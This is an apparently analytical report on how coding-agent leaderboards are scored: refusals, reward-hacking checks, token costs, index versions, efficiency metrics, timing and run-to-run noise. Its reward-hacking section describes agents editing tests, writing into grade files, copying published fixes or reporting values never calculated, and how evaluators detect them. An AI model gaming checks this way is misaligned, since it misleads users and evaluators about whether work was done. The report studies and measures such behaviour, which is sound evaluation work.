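A run that ends in an error, exceeds the time limit or stops because of a safety refusal scores zero on every benchmark. Refusals matter because some tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, and providers often block such work. Refusals can lower an agent's score by at most its blocked rate, so an agent with 2% of its runs blocked has lost at most 2 points.

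If a provider's safety system stops a run, Artificial Analysis repeats it up to ten times and gives a zero only if every attempt fails. If the model itself declines, the run gets a zero and isn't repeated. If the provider blocks half of all attempts at a task at random, the chance of eleven blocks in a row is about 1 in 2,000, so the agent loses almost nothing. A model that declines the same task half the time loses half of its possible score there, although a user would be turned away equally often in both cases. The published refusal rate leaves out attempts that a later one replaced, so it doesn't show how often the provider blocked a run.

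When a model refuses a task, some agents switch to another model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis scores the finished run as usual. This is a fair test of the product a developer would use, but part of the score may come from a model other than the one named in the row.

### Reward hacking

Agents have internet access on FrontierCode, and the tasks come from public projects, so an agent may be able to find the original fix. A program written by Cognition scans the record of each run and gives a zero outright if the agent used the reference solution, opened the original pull request (the developers' proposal containing the fix) or downloaded the fixed code. If a run would otherwise have passed but shows less clear signs, such as fetching files from a copy of the project, Claude Opus 5.5 judges them.

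On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full record of every run that passes. It looks for agents that edited the tests, wrote their own result into the grade file, copied the solution or reported a value they had never calculated. Agents may install packages and read documentation. They may also search for the answer, if they fail to find it and then work it out. The methodology describes no comparable check for SWE-Atlas, although that dataset is public.

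How a leaderboard treats these runs can reverse a ranking. Take an imaginary agent that passes 96% of its runs when it fetches the published fix and 71% when it stays off the network, the rates Liu and Han measured. It fetches the fix in half of its runs, while a rival never does so and passes 60%:

| Rule | Agent that copies half the time | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Count every pass | 83.5% | 60% |
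| Give copied solutions zero | 35.5% | 60% |
| Cut off the network | about 71% | 60% |

Liu and Han cut off the network, which better shows what an agent can do by itself. Artificial Analysis gives zeros for reward hacking, so its score combines ability with the tendency to copy. That tendency matters to a buyer, since an agent that edits tests to make them pass is dangerous in any project. Looking up an existing fix is less clearly bad, since a developer whose bug already had a public fix would probably be glad if the agent found it. But most bugs in private code have no public fix, and a benchmark that let agents copy would be a poor measure of how they handle those bugs. The company also publishes the share of runs that passed and then lost their score for reward hacking, which would be 48% for the agent in the table. Having that number next to the score lets readers tell a weak agent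 from a capable one that copies.

### What a run costs

Artificial Analysis counts several kinds of tokens when it calculates cost. Vendors discount the input that a model rereads at each step (cache reads), but some charge extra to store new input for rereading (cache writes). Output tokens include the final text and usually the reasoning, which Artificial Analysis also reports separately.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5 and the changes from Opus 5. Here they are applied to an invented run in which the model reads 2 million tokens, 95% of them from the cache:

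| Kind of token | Number | Opus 5, per million | Cost | Opus 5.5, per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 1,900,000 | $0.50 | $0.95 | $0.20 | $0.38 |
| Cache writes | 100,000 | $6.25 | $0.63 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Output | 20,000 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| Total | | | $2.08 | | $1.28 |

This run became 38% cheaper because the price of cache reads fell by 60%. The prices for ordinary input and output, which most announcements lead with, fell by only 20%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving on typical workloads at 40%. Franzen attributes that saving partly to the new model using fewer tokens, but the price cuts alone save nearly as much on a run like this one.

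The share of input that comes from the cache matters just as much. Without a cache, the Opus 5.5 run would cost $8.40. With 80% of the input from the cache instead of 95%, it would cost $2.72, more than twice the original figure. The agent doesn't fully control this share, because some providers send successive requests to different servers, and a server that lacks the stored text has to process it again.

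In July 2026 Artificial Analysis calculated cost using the cache reads from its own runs. It deliberately avoided special settings that would have increased them, because typical users don't have those settings. Since version 2.1 it has instead combined the token counts with continuing measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate, so an unusually low hit rate at one provider during a run no longer makes an agent look expensive. However, a typical rate for the model may hide differences in how well harnesses use the cache. For example, a harness that keeps rewriting the start of the conversation will get fewer cache reads.

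The dollar figures are also list prices for developers who pay by the token. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* acknowledges that many people use coding agents through a monthly subscription. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another run until they reach their plan's limit, so ranking agents by list price may not show which ones give subscribers the most for their money. The figures also leave out the cost of the servers a team runs and of the time its engineers spend supervising the agents.

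### Why list prices mislead

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use, so buyers need cost charts as well as token prices. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming problems. It defined a model's listed price as the sum of its input and output prices. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run.

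Gemini 3 Flash's listed input and output prices added up to $3.50, 78% less than GPT-5.2's $15.75. But Gemini cost more to run over all nine sets, at $643 compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where Gemini cost $163 and GPT-5.2 cost $51. Adding input and output prices together is a crude way to rank models, but it didn't cause this reversal, since Gemini was cheaper on both.

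The cause was mostly thinking tokens. Both models solved the same competition problem correctly, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without the charge for thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8. In the May 2026 revision of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, which covers 12 sets of tasks and includes agents, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use in 32% of comparisons.

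A coding agent's costs break down differently from those of a model that answers single questions. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in the OpenHands harness on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. Input tokens drove the cost, even with caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they studied more closely, cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks, even though cached input is discounted. The price of cached input can therefore matter more for a coding agent than the output price, which people usually compare. The two prices can also change by different amounts. OpenAI charges 20% less for ordinary input and output with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra, but 60% less for cached input, which fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens.

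Token use also depends heavily on the model. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and Kimi K2 had the lowest success rate of the eight models. The differences persisted on the 230 tasks that every model solved, so they weren't just due to some models struggling with harder problems. But they were larger on the 100 tasks that no model solved, where GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the 230 solved by all, and Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. A benchmark full of difficult tasks will therefore make an agent that keeps working on tasks it can't solve look especially expensive. The gap may be much smaller on a team's routine work.

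Asking the agent to estimate its cost beforehand is a poor substitute for measuring it. Bai and colleagues had models inspect each task and predict their own token use. The predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. Even measured costs are only averages, and the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost twice as much as the cheapest.

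GPT-6 Astra's prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used about a third as many tokens on the Coding Agent Index, so the two cost about the same per task. On the Intelligence Index, where it used only about 10% fewer output tokens, it cost 75% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the cost ratio between two models can vary this much with the work, a buyer needs costs measured on the kind of work the agent will do.

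### Eight versions in seven months

The index has changed almost every month. A dash means that the company left that part alone:

| Version | Start (2026) | Changing code | Terminal work | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Partial credit |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE | – | – |
| 1.2 | July | – | – | Pass or fail |
| 1.3 | July | – | – | Refined pass-fail rule |
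| 1.4 | August | – | Terminal-Bench 2.1, checks for reward hacking | – |
| 1.5 | September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | New judge, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 | – | New judge, GPT-6 Luna, with five votes |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | – |

By November, the questions about code were the only part of the index that still came from one of the original benchmarks, and their grading had changed four times. The weights of individual tasks had also shifted. In September, one terminal task counted as much as 1.7 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE. Now it counts as much as two tasks from FrontierCode.

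Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. Between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. In an index that gives the benchmark a third of the weight, this alone would lower Opus's score by 3 points and Kimi's by almost 9, although neither model had changed. Rankings can change too, as when SWE-2 fell from third of the eight models to sixth. The harder tasks may have exposed a real weakness, or SWE-2 may have been better suited to the old ones, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

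Artificial Analysis advises readers to compare agents within one version of the index and not to treat it as a "timeless absolute score". For language models, it launched a separate Progress Index in October, which puts capability over time on one scale. Coding agents need something similar. The simplest method would be to run a few older agents on each new version and publish their old and new scores, so that readers could see how much of a change in score came from the tasks. For Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same tasks as 4.0 but better verifiers, the company regraded the saved results of earlier runs. This is cheaper than running the agents again, but it works only when the tasks stay the same.

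Frequent revision is still better than leaving the tasks unchanged. SWE-bench Verified kept its tasks for two years, and its scores stopped separating the best agents. Several of the index's revisions also fixed faults, such as verifiers that rejected valid solutions. But a score from this index is of little use without its version number, and it would be wrong to plot the scores from May to November as one line.

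### Whether cost belongs in the score

Kapoor and colleagues argue that spending more can buy a higher success rate, which is a reason to include cost. Vendors know that people quote the headline score, so a score that ignores cost encourages them to submit agents at the highest reasoning effort. Such a score can also hide real progress. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on coding, but OpenAI had cut the price.

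Including cost would create other problems. An agent's score would change whenever its vendor changed a price. It would also have changed in November, when Artificial Analysis changed how it treated the cache, although no agent had become better or cheaper. The ranking would also be based on prices that subscribers don't pay.

The company would also have to decide what a success is worth, and no fixed formula would be right for every buyer. Suppose each point stands for one more task solved per 100, and one agent scores 3 points higher than another but costs $1 more per task. Over 100 tasks, the buyer pays $100 extra for three more successes, or about $33 each. That is a low price for fixing a fault that has taken down a payment system, but a high one for fixing a spelling mistake on a help page.

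Keeping cost out of the score is the better choice for a public index with such varied readers, provided they see the cost at the same time. Separate charts make it too easy to look at the first one and stop. A table with each agent's score, cost and time in one row would be better. It would have shown at once that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 were level on score in September and that one cost less than half as much as the other.

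## SWE-Effi: success within a budget of tokens, money or time

The Coding Agent Index excludes cost and time from its score. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) instead gives less credit for a solved task the more of a resource the agent used to solve it. The method needs a cap on that resource, such as $1 per task. An agent that solves a task with almost none of the budget gets nearly full credit, one that uses half of it gets half credit, and one that fails or goes over the cap gets nothing.

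SWE-Effi calculates four such scores, capping each task at 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of inference time (waiting for the model) or 30 minutes of local time (work on the agent's own machine, such as running tests).

### The area under the curve

The score comes from a curve that shows, for each amount x of the resource, the share of tasks the agent solved using x or less. Fan and colleagues take the area under this curve from zero to the cap B, then divide it by B so the result lies between 0 and 1.

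The area has a simple form. If there are N tasks, each solved task lifts the curve by 1/N at the point x where the agent solved it, and the curve stays lifted until the cap. The task therefore adds a rectangle that is 1/N high and B − x wide. Dividing its area by B gives

credit for one solved task = (1 − x/B) / N

A failed task never lifts the curve, so it adds nothing. If all the successes fall within the cap, the credits add up to

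score = success rate × (1 − average use per solved task / B)

Here are two invented agents on four tasks, with a cap of 30 minutes:

| Task | Slow agent | Credit | Quick agent | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved in 6 min | 0.8 | Solved in 3 min | 0.9 |
| 2 | Solved in 15 min | 0.5 | Solved in 3 min | 0.9 |
| 3 | Solved in 24 min | 0.2 | Failed after 2 min | 0 |
| 4 | Failed after 29 min | 0 | Failed after 2 min | 0 |
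| Score | | 37.5% | | 45% |

The quick agent wins although it solved two tasks and the slow one solved three.

The score can also be read as the probability that the agent solves a randomly chosen task before the budget runs out, if the user's budget is equally likely to be any amount between zero and the cap. This assumes that the agent would work the same way whatever the budget, but an agent told it had only five minutes might skip some tests. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must decide during the run how to divide a fixed pool of credits among tokens, local tests and elapsed time. SWE-Effi instead applies its caps afterwards, to runs that finished under other limits.

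### The 2025 rankings

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Fan and colleagues took five harnesses from the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard in May 2025 and combined each with three inexpensive models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. All 15 combinations attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the best of them solved 48%. These are the results with Qwen3-32B, in percent:

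| Harness | Success rate | Token score | Cost score | Local time score | Inference time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48.0 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 30.3 | 29.9 |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 33.1 |
| OpenHands | 34.0 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 32.7 | 30.7 |
| SWE-agent | 28.0 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 19.7 |
| Agentless-mini | 28.0 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 27.2 |

Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps, in which it finds the faulty code, writes many candidate patches and uses tests to choose one. It needs few tokens, so it keeps its lead on tokens and cost. But it averaged 728 seconds of local work per task, compared with 35 for AutoCodeRover, and it drops to third on local time. AutoCodeRover comes first on both time scores, although it solved 19 tasks and Agentless solved 24.

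The results here also depended on the pairing of harness and model. SWE-agent's token score fell from 21.8% with Qwen3-32B to 5.1% with GPT-4o-mini, and its average input rose from 440,000 to over 8 million tokens per task.

### Checking the scores

Fan and colleagues also published the average resources that successful runs used, so readers can check the scores with the formula. Agentless with Qwen3-32B used 54,400 tokens per solved task, so its score should be 48% × (1 − 54,400/2,000,000) = 46.7%, which matches the published figure. The formula reproduces nine of the 15 token scores to within 0.1 points. Some of the others are too low. For example, OpenHands with Qwen3-32B should score about 30%, but its published score is 22.7%.

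The inference time scores fit much less well. Agentless averaged 209 seconds of inference time over all tasks and 151 seconds over the ones it solved. The cap is 1,800 seconds, so Agentless used about 8% of it per success and should score 44.0%. The published score of 29.9% would require an average of almost 680 seconds per success. A few very long runs can't explain the gap. A success beyond the cap earns zero credit, but the formula would give it negative credit, which would make the calculated score too low. By the same calculation AutoCodeRover should score 36.9%, so Agentless would still be ahead on the reported times, and the published reversal on inference time is doubtful.

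The reversal on local time remains when the score is recalculated. Agentless used 678 seconds per solved task, which gives 29.9%, close to the published 30.3%. AutoCodeRover also scores higher on total time, which is what a developer experiences. Its successful runs took 85 seconds, for a score of about 36%, compared with 829 seconds and about 26% for Agentless.

But Fan and colleagues switched off parallel processing in all five harnesses to make the timings comparable. This probably slowed Agentless most, since it could otherwise test many of its candidate patches at the same time. A developer with several processor cores might wait much less than 829 seconds.

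### Failed runs cost nothing

A failed task scores zero whether the agent gives up after ten seconds or uses the whole budget. SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini failed 45 of its 50 tasks. It used an average of 8.9 million tokens on each failure and 1.9 million on each success, so about 98% of its tokens went to failures. Its token score would still have been 5.1% if it had abandoned those 45 tasks immediately.

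This is an odd omission, because Fan and colleagues themselves draw attention to "expensive failures". Failed runs used more tokens on average than successful ones in 14 of the 15 combinations. With AutoCodeRover and GPT-4o-mini they used 13 times as many, though only six runs succeeded. With Agentless and GPT-4o-mini the averages were nearly equal, because Agentless makes about 80 model calls whether or not it succeeds. Some of the extra token use must reflect harder tasks. SWE-agent also had a limit of $1 per task, which buys many tokens from a cheap model, so its failing runs could continue for a long time.

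One fix is to subtract x/B for each failed run as well. The score would then be the success rate minus the average of x/B over all runs. For local time with Qwen3-32B, AutoCodeRover would score 36% and Agentless about 8%, widening the gap from under 8 points to 28.

Other leaderboards that measure only successful runs have the same problem. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, which tested one model in 12 harness configurations on the company's own platform, ranks speed by the median time of successful tasks. It reports cost both for successful tasks alone and for all tasks, and the two rankings differ. OpenCode was the cheapest configuration on successful tasks, at a median of 6 cents, but fourth cheapest over all tasks, at $3.24.

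Penalizing failed runs makes a score more dependent on the verifier. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found and corrected defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the corrected tasks, 28.8% of the tokens originally attributed to failed runs went to work that the new version accepts as solvable. A penalty for failed runs would therefore have penalized agents for some of the benchmark's defects. This is a reason to repair the verifier, but it doesn't justify leaving failures unpenalized.

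### What the cap decides

Before dividing by B and N, the total credit is the sum of B − x over the solved tasks. With money as the resource, this is the profit of someone who earns B for each solved task and pays only for successful runs. With a $1 cap, a solved task is therefore worth $1. With a 30-minute cap, saving a minute on a solved task is worth one-thirtieth of solving another.

The winner can therefore depend on the cap. In the example, the slow and quick agents tie at 39 minutes, and the slow agent leads by 66% to 49% at two hours. In the 2025 results, Agentless would catch up with AutoCodeRover on local time at a cap of about 54 minutes and lead at any longer one. A developer waiting at a screen might choose ten minutes and a team that queues work overnight might choose eight hours, so a published score for 30 minutes is no use to either. Publishing the whole curve would let each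 reader pick a budget.

Some of the four caps are also stricter than others. At the prices SWE-Effi uses, 2 million input tokens cost 20 cents with Qwen3-32B, so the $1 cap allows about five times as many. Agentless spent so little of the $1 that its cost score, 47.1%, is almost the same as its success rate.

Caps also go out of date. Claude Opus 5, the leader in Vals AI's table, averaged $1.29 per task, so its more expensive successes would count as failures under the $1 cap. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.6 points behind and averaged 10 cents per task. If successful runs cost about the same as the average run, it would score higher than Opus under any cap below roughly $190, so choosing Opus on this measure means valuing a solved task at more than that amount. The token cap has also become strict. Opus used 1.09 million tokens per task, which would reduce its 97% success rate to a score of about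 44%.

### Turning tokens into seconds

Fan and colleagues did not want to rank agents by raw response times, because these depend on the network and on each provider's machines. They used 515,041 logged model calls, with GPT-4o-mini as the reference model, to fit an equation that predicts how long a call should take:

seconds = 1.457 + 0.00004266 × input tokens + 0.004999 × output tokens

The first term is a fixed delay, the second is the time to read the input, and the third is the time to write the output, which takes 117 times as long per token as reading. A call with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens takes 1.46 + 0.43 + 2.50 = 4.4 seconds.

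On the 10% of calls held back for testing, the equation explained 79% of the variation in response times (R² = 0.79). It removes the effect of a busy server or a slow connection, so two harnesses that send and receive the same numbers of tokens with the same model get the same time. That makes it reasonable for comparing harnesses that use the same model.

The inference time score is a poor way to compare models or providers, because it assumes they all write about 200 output tokens per second. For the same token counts, a model that really writes 50 tokens per second gets the same time as one that writes 400, and a provider gains nothing by buying faster chips. The score is in effect a second token score, with a much heavier weight on output.

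Fan and colleagues say they applied the equation to every call, but their published averages match it only if the fixed delay is added once per task. Agentless made 83 calls per task with Qwen3-32B, so its average leaves out about two minutes of delay. With the missing delays added, Agentless would still lead AutoCodeRover on inference time, by about 41% to 37%.

The number of calls can matter more for speed than the number of tokens. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) timed computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. With its reasoning effort raised from low to medium, Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated 2.6 times as many tokens but finished in 268 seconds instead of 492. It needed about 33 steps instead of 56 because it repeated fewer failed actions. An estimate based mainly on output tokens would have predicted a slower agent.

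Assuming a common token speed can hide which agent finishes first, as the same experiments show. Claude Opus 5 at low effort took 86 seconds per task and GPT-6 Astra at low effort took 90. But Opus generated more tokens, and when Aggarwal and colleagues recalculated the times at one token rate for all models, it was slower than Astra. The recalculated time is useful to a developer who wants to know which agent works more efficiently, while someone waiting for the result needs the measured time. A leaderboard should publish the measured time and include the recalculated time to help explain it.

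### Timing real runs

Measured times are useful only if the evaluator controls the conditions. Aggarwal and colleagues start the clock when the agent receives its instruction and stop it when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. They exclude machine start-up and verification, run every agent on the same kind of virtual machine, and record the agent's time separately from the desktop's. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 89.5 seconds per task over five repeats of the test, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds. That variation is small enough to distinguish Astra from an agent that takes two minutes, but the four-second gap between Opus and Astra is less certain.

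Splitting the time also reveals causes that a total would hide. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection to the desktop, which cut the desktop's share from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But the total rose to 99 seconds, because screenshots now arrived before menus and dialogs had opened, and the agent took extra steps to wait and look again.

Evaluators don't control how fast a provider runs a model. The times in *cua-speedrun* reflect conditions on the days of testing, and a provider can change its speed afterwards. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of Java programming tasks, reached several models through companies such as OpenRouter and lists response times and routing among the factors outside its control. Each published time therefore needs a date and the name of the provider. Repeating some runs at different hours would show how much the provider's load affects the results.

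Parallel runs cause delays on the evaluator's machine, in addition to those from the rate limits that led the Princeton group to leave time off its leaderboard. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes a way to study these machine delays. The researchers first ran tasks one at a time and recorded every model output and the delay at each step. They then sent between 0.5 and 6 requests per second and measured how the delays, processor load and memory use changed. If neither processor nor memory explained a slowdown, they checked the disk. An evaluator could use a similar test to find how many agents a machine can run before they slow each other down.

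Hardware can affect an agent's success rate as well as its speed. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by up to 6 percentage points between the most and least generous machine settings. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, is a good example of how to report such details. It gives the processor model, the four or eight cores and 4 to 32 GiB of memory allotted to each task, and the eight-hour limit. It excludes runs interrupted by a provider's failure but keeps those in which the agent itself ran out of memory. This is fair because a user would also suffer from an agent that exhausts the machine.

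A tight time limit can lower an agent's success rate when the provider is slow, because runs that exceed the limit count as failures. To address this, Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, after trial runs with ample resources showed which limits would not affect the scores. Frontier models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still did occasionally, and it used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. With such a long limit, the success rate shows what an agent can do eventually, and readers need a separate time column to see how long it takes.

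### Runs that last up to 20 hours

SWE-Effi's 30-minute caps would be far too short for FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long programming projects. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents averaged 11 hours per task on the first version and failed almost all of the tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version, which has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig or training a weather-forecasting model. Each agent gets up to 20 hours per task and five attempts at each. The verifier gives partial credit from 0 to 100%.

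The leaderboard ranks agents by their average score over the five attempts and reports average cost and wall-clock time separately. Measured time suits this work much better than an estimate from tokens. An agent training a forecasting model may wait hours for the training to finish while generating hardly any text, and the SWE-Effi equation would count almost none of that wait. Brief delays at a provider also matter less in an 11-hour run than in a three-minute one.

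The timings still have limits. All the models run at maximum reasoning effort, so the board can't show whether a lower setting would do nearly as well in half the time. Five attempts at 34 tasks could take up to 3,400 hours per model, or 142 days if run one after another, so the evaluators almost certainly have to run many at once.

Average time and average score also don't show when an agent made its progress. An agent that reaches 40% in two hours and 45% after 18 would be listed at 18 hours, although many users would stop it at two. FrontierSWE's evaluators could save each agent's work at fixed times and score every copy, which would produce a curve of score against elapsed time without anyone having to choose a time limit.

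## How far scores move between identical runs

Many of the scores compared so far come from a single run of each task, and repeating the runs can give a different score. The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points that Jarmak cites comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a study at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. It tested three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

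DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The table gives the average score in percent, followed by the standard deviation between runs, which is roughly how far a single run's score tends to fall from the average:

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
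| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Some differences here are far too large to be noise, such as the 29-point gap between Devstral-2's scores in its two harnesses. But a new agent that beats an old one by 2 points in a single run may have done so by chance.

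The gap between the best and worst scores is a poor measure of noise because it tends to grow as evaluators add runs. With ten runs, it averages about three standard deviations. The Princeton group's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* board uses the lowest and highest scores as its "confidence intervals". With two runs, both scores have about a 50% chance of falling on the same side of the agent's true average, which leaves that average outside the interval.

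### Why identical runs diverge

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. At temperatures above 0, the model picks each token at random from the likely ones, so two runs soon differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference typically came at the fifth token.

Runs at temperature 0 first differed at about token 56, even though the model always takes the most probable token at that setting. Servers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model takes. At temperature 0, the standard deviation was at least as large as at the recommended temperature in all six rows, and DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 to 15 points lower.

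Bjarnason and colleagues traced one pair of runs in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a Django class. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched only the file where it expected to find the class, then inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. One pair can't prove that the wording caused the failure, but it shows how a small difference can change what the agent reads and therefore what it does next.

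Runs can also diverge without changing the score, since two routes may both lead to a correct fix. Scores vary between identical runs because the agent solves some tasks only some of the time.

### At least once or every time

Two measures describe these tasks: pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k (success in all k). Suppose an evaluator runs a task m times and the agent solves it c times. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for that task are

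- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

For a task solved in 3 of 5 runs, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two runs. Three of these pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 3/10 and pass@2 is 9/10. The other values follow in the same way:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
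| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Squaring the observed 60% success rate gives 0.36 for pass^2, but this method overestimates on average because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. The formulas avoid this error, but they can't estimate either measure when k is larger than the number of runs.

A leaderboard averages the values over all tasks. These are two of the KTH results at the recommended temperatures:

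| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

DeepSWE-preview would be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks in all five runs, 37.4% in only some and 47.1% in none. For Devstral-2, the share solved in only some runs would be 27.1%. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five runs (pass@5) and only 0.5% every time (pass^5), so its results depend mostly on the task. The paper's introduction gives a gap of up to 24.9 points between best and worst case, but that figure is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is wider, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

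The two measures can rank agents differently. SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard built from recent GitHub issues, ran each model five times on 57 tasks:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 40 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | 62.8% | 40 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 42 | 24 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is slightly ahead for a team that can retry and recognise a correct patch, but Claude Opus 4.6 is clearly better for unattended work. The leaderboard has a column for pass@5 and should add one for pass^5, which can be calculated from the same runs, even though repeated success is only one part of reliability.

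### Noise from runs and noise from tasks

Repeating the same tasks shows how much an agent's score varies on those tasks, but not how it would have done on a different set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Their scores don't vary between runs, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because the standard deviation from the choice of questions is about 5 correct answers.

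Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to combine the two kinds of noise in a standard error, which estimates how far a score is likely to be from its true value. For n independent tasks with K runs each,

standard error = √((T + R/K) / n)

T is the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and R is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks only R/K, while adding tasks shrinks the whole expression. With one run per task and pass-or-fail results, the formula reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate.

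For DeepSWE-preview, which scored 34.4% on 500 tasks, the standard error of a single run is 2.1 points. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, and because variances add, the choice of tasks must account for another 1.5. Averaging ten runs would lower the standard error to 1.6 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 1.5. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

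Readers who only want to know how agents perform on these 500 tasks can ignore the noise from tasks. Most readers want to predict how agents will do on other work, so they need to account for both the noise from tasks and the noise between runs. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench for basing their confidence intervals only on noise between runs.

Lowering the temperature is a bad way to make scores look steadier. Suppose that at temperature 0 a model always solved the tasks it had solved 60% of the time, and never solved those it had solved 40% of the time. The noise between runs would vanish, but the differences between tasks would grow. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between tasks (T) triples.

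The formula can also give errors that are too small, because it assumes that tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from only 12 projects, so an agent that knows Django well will gain on many tasks at once. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that standard errors based on the normal distribution also greatly understate the uncertainty when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, an agent that solved all 57 tasks in a benchmark would get a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, would put its true success rate between about 94% and 100%.

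### Comparing two agents

If two agents attempted different tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Agents on a leaderboard usually attempt the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. The evaluator subtracts agent B's result from agent A's on each task and calculates

paired standard error = √(variance of the differences / n)

Tasks that are hard for both agents or easy for both now add little noise. Here are invented results for two agents with one run on each of 500 tasks:

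| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 268 | 62 |
| A failed | 47 | 123 |

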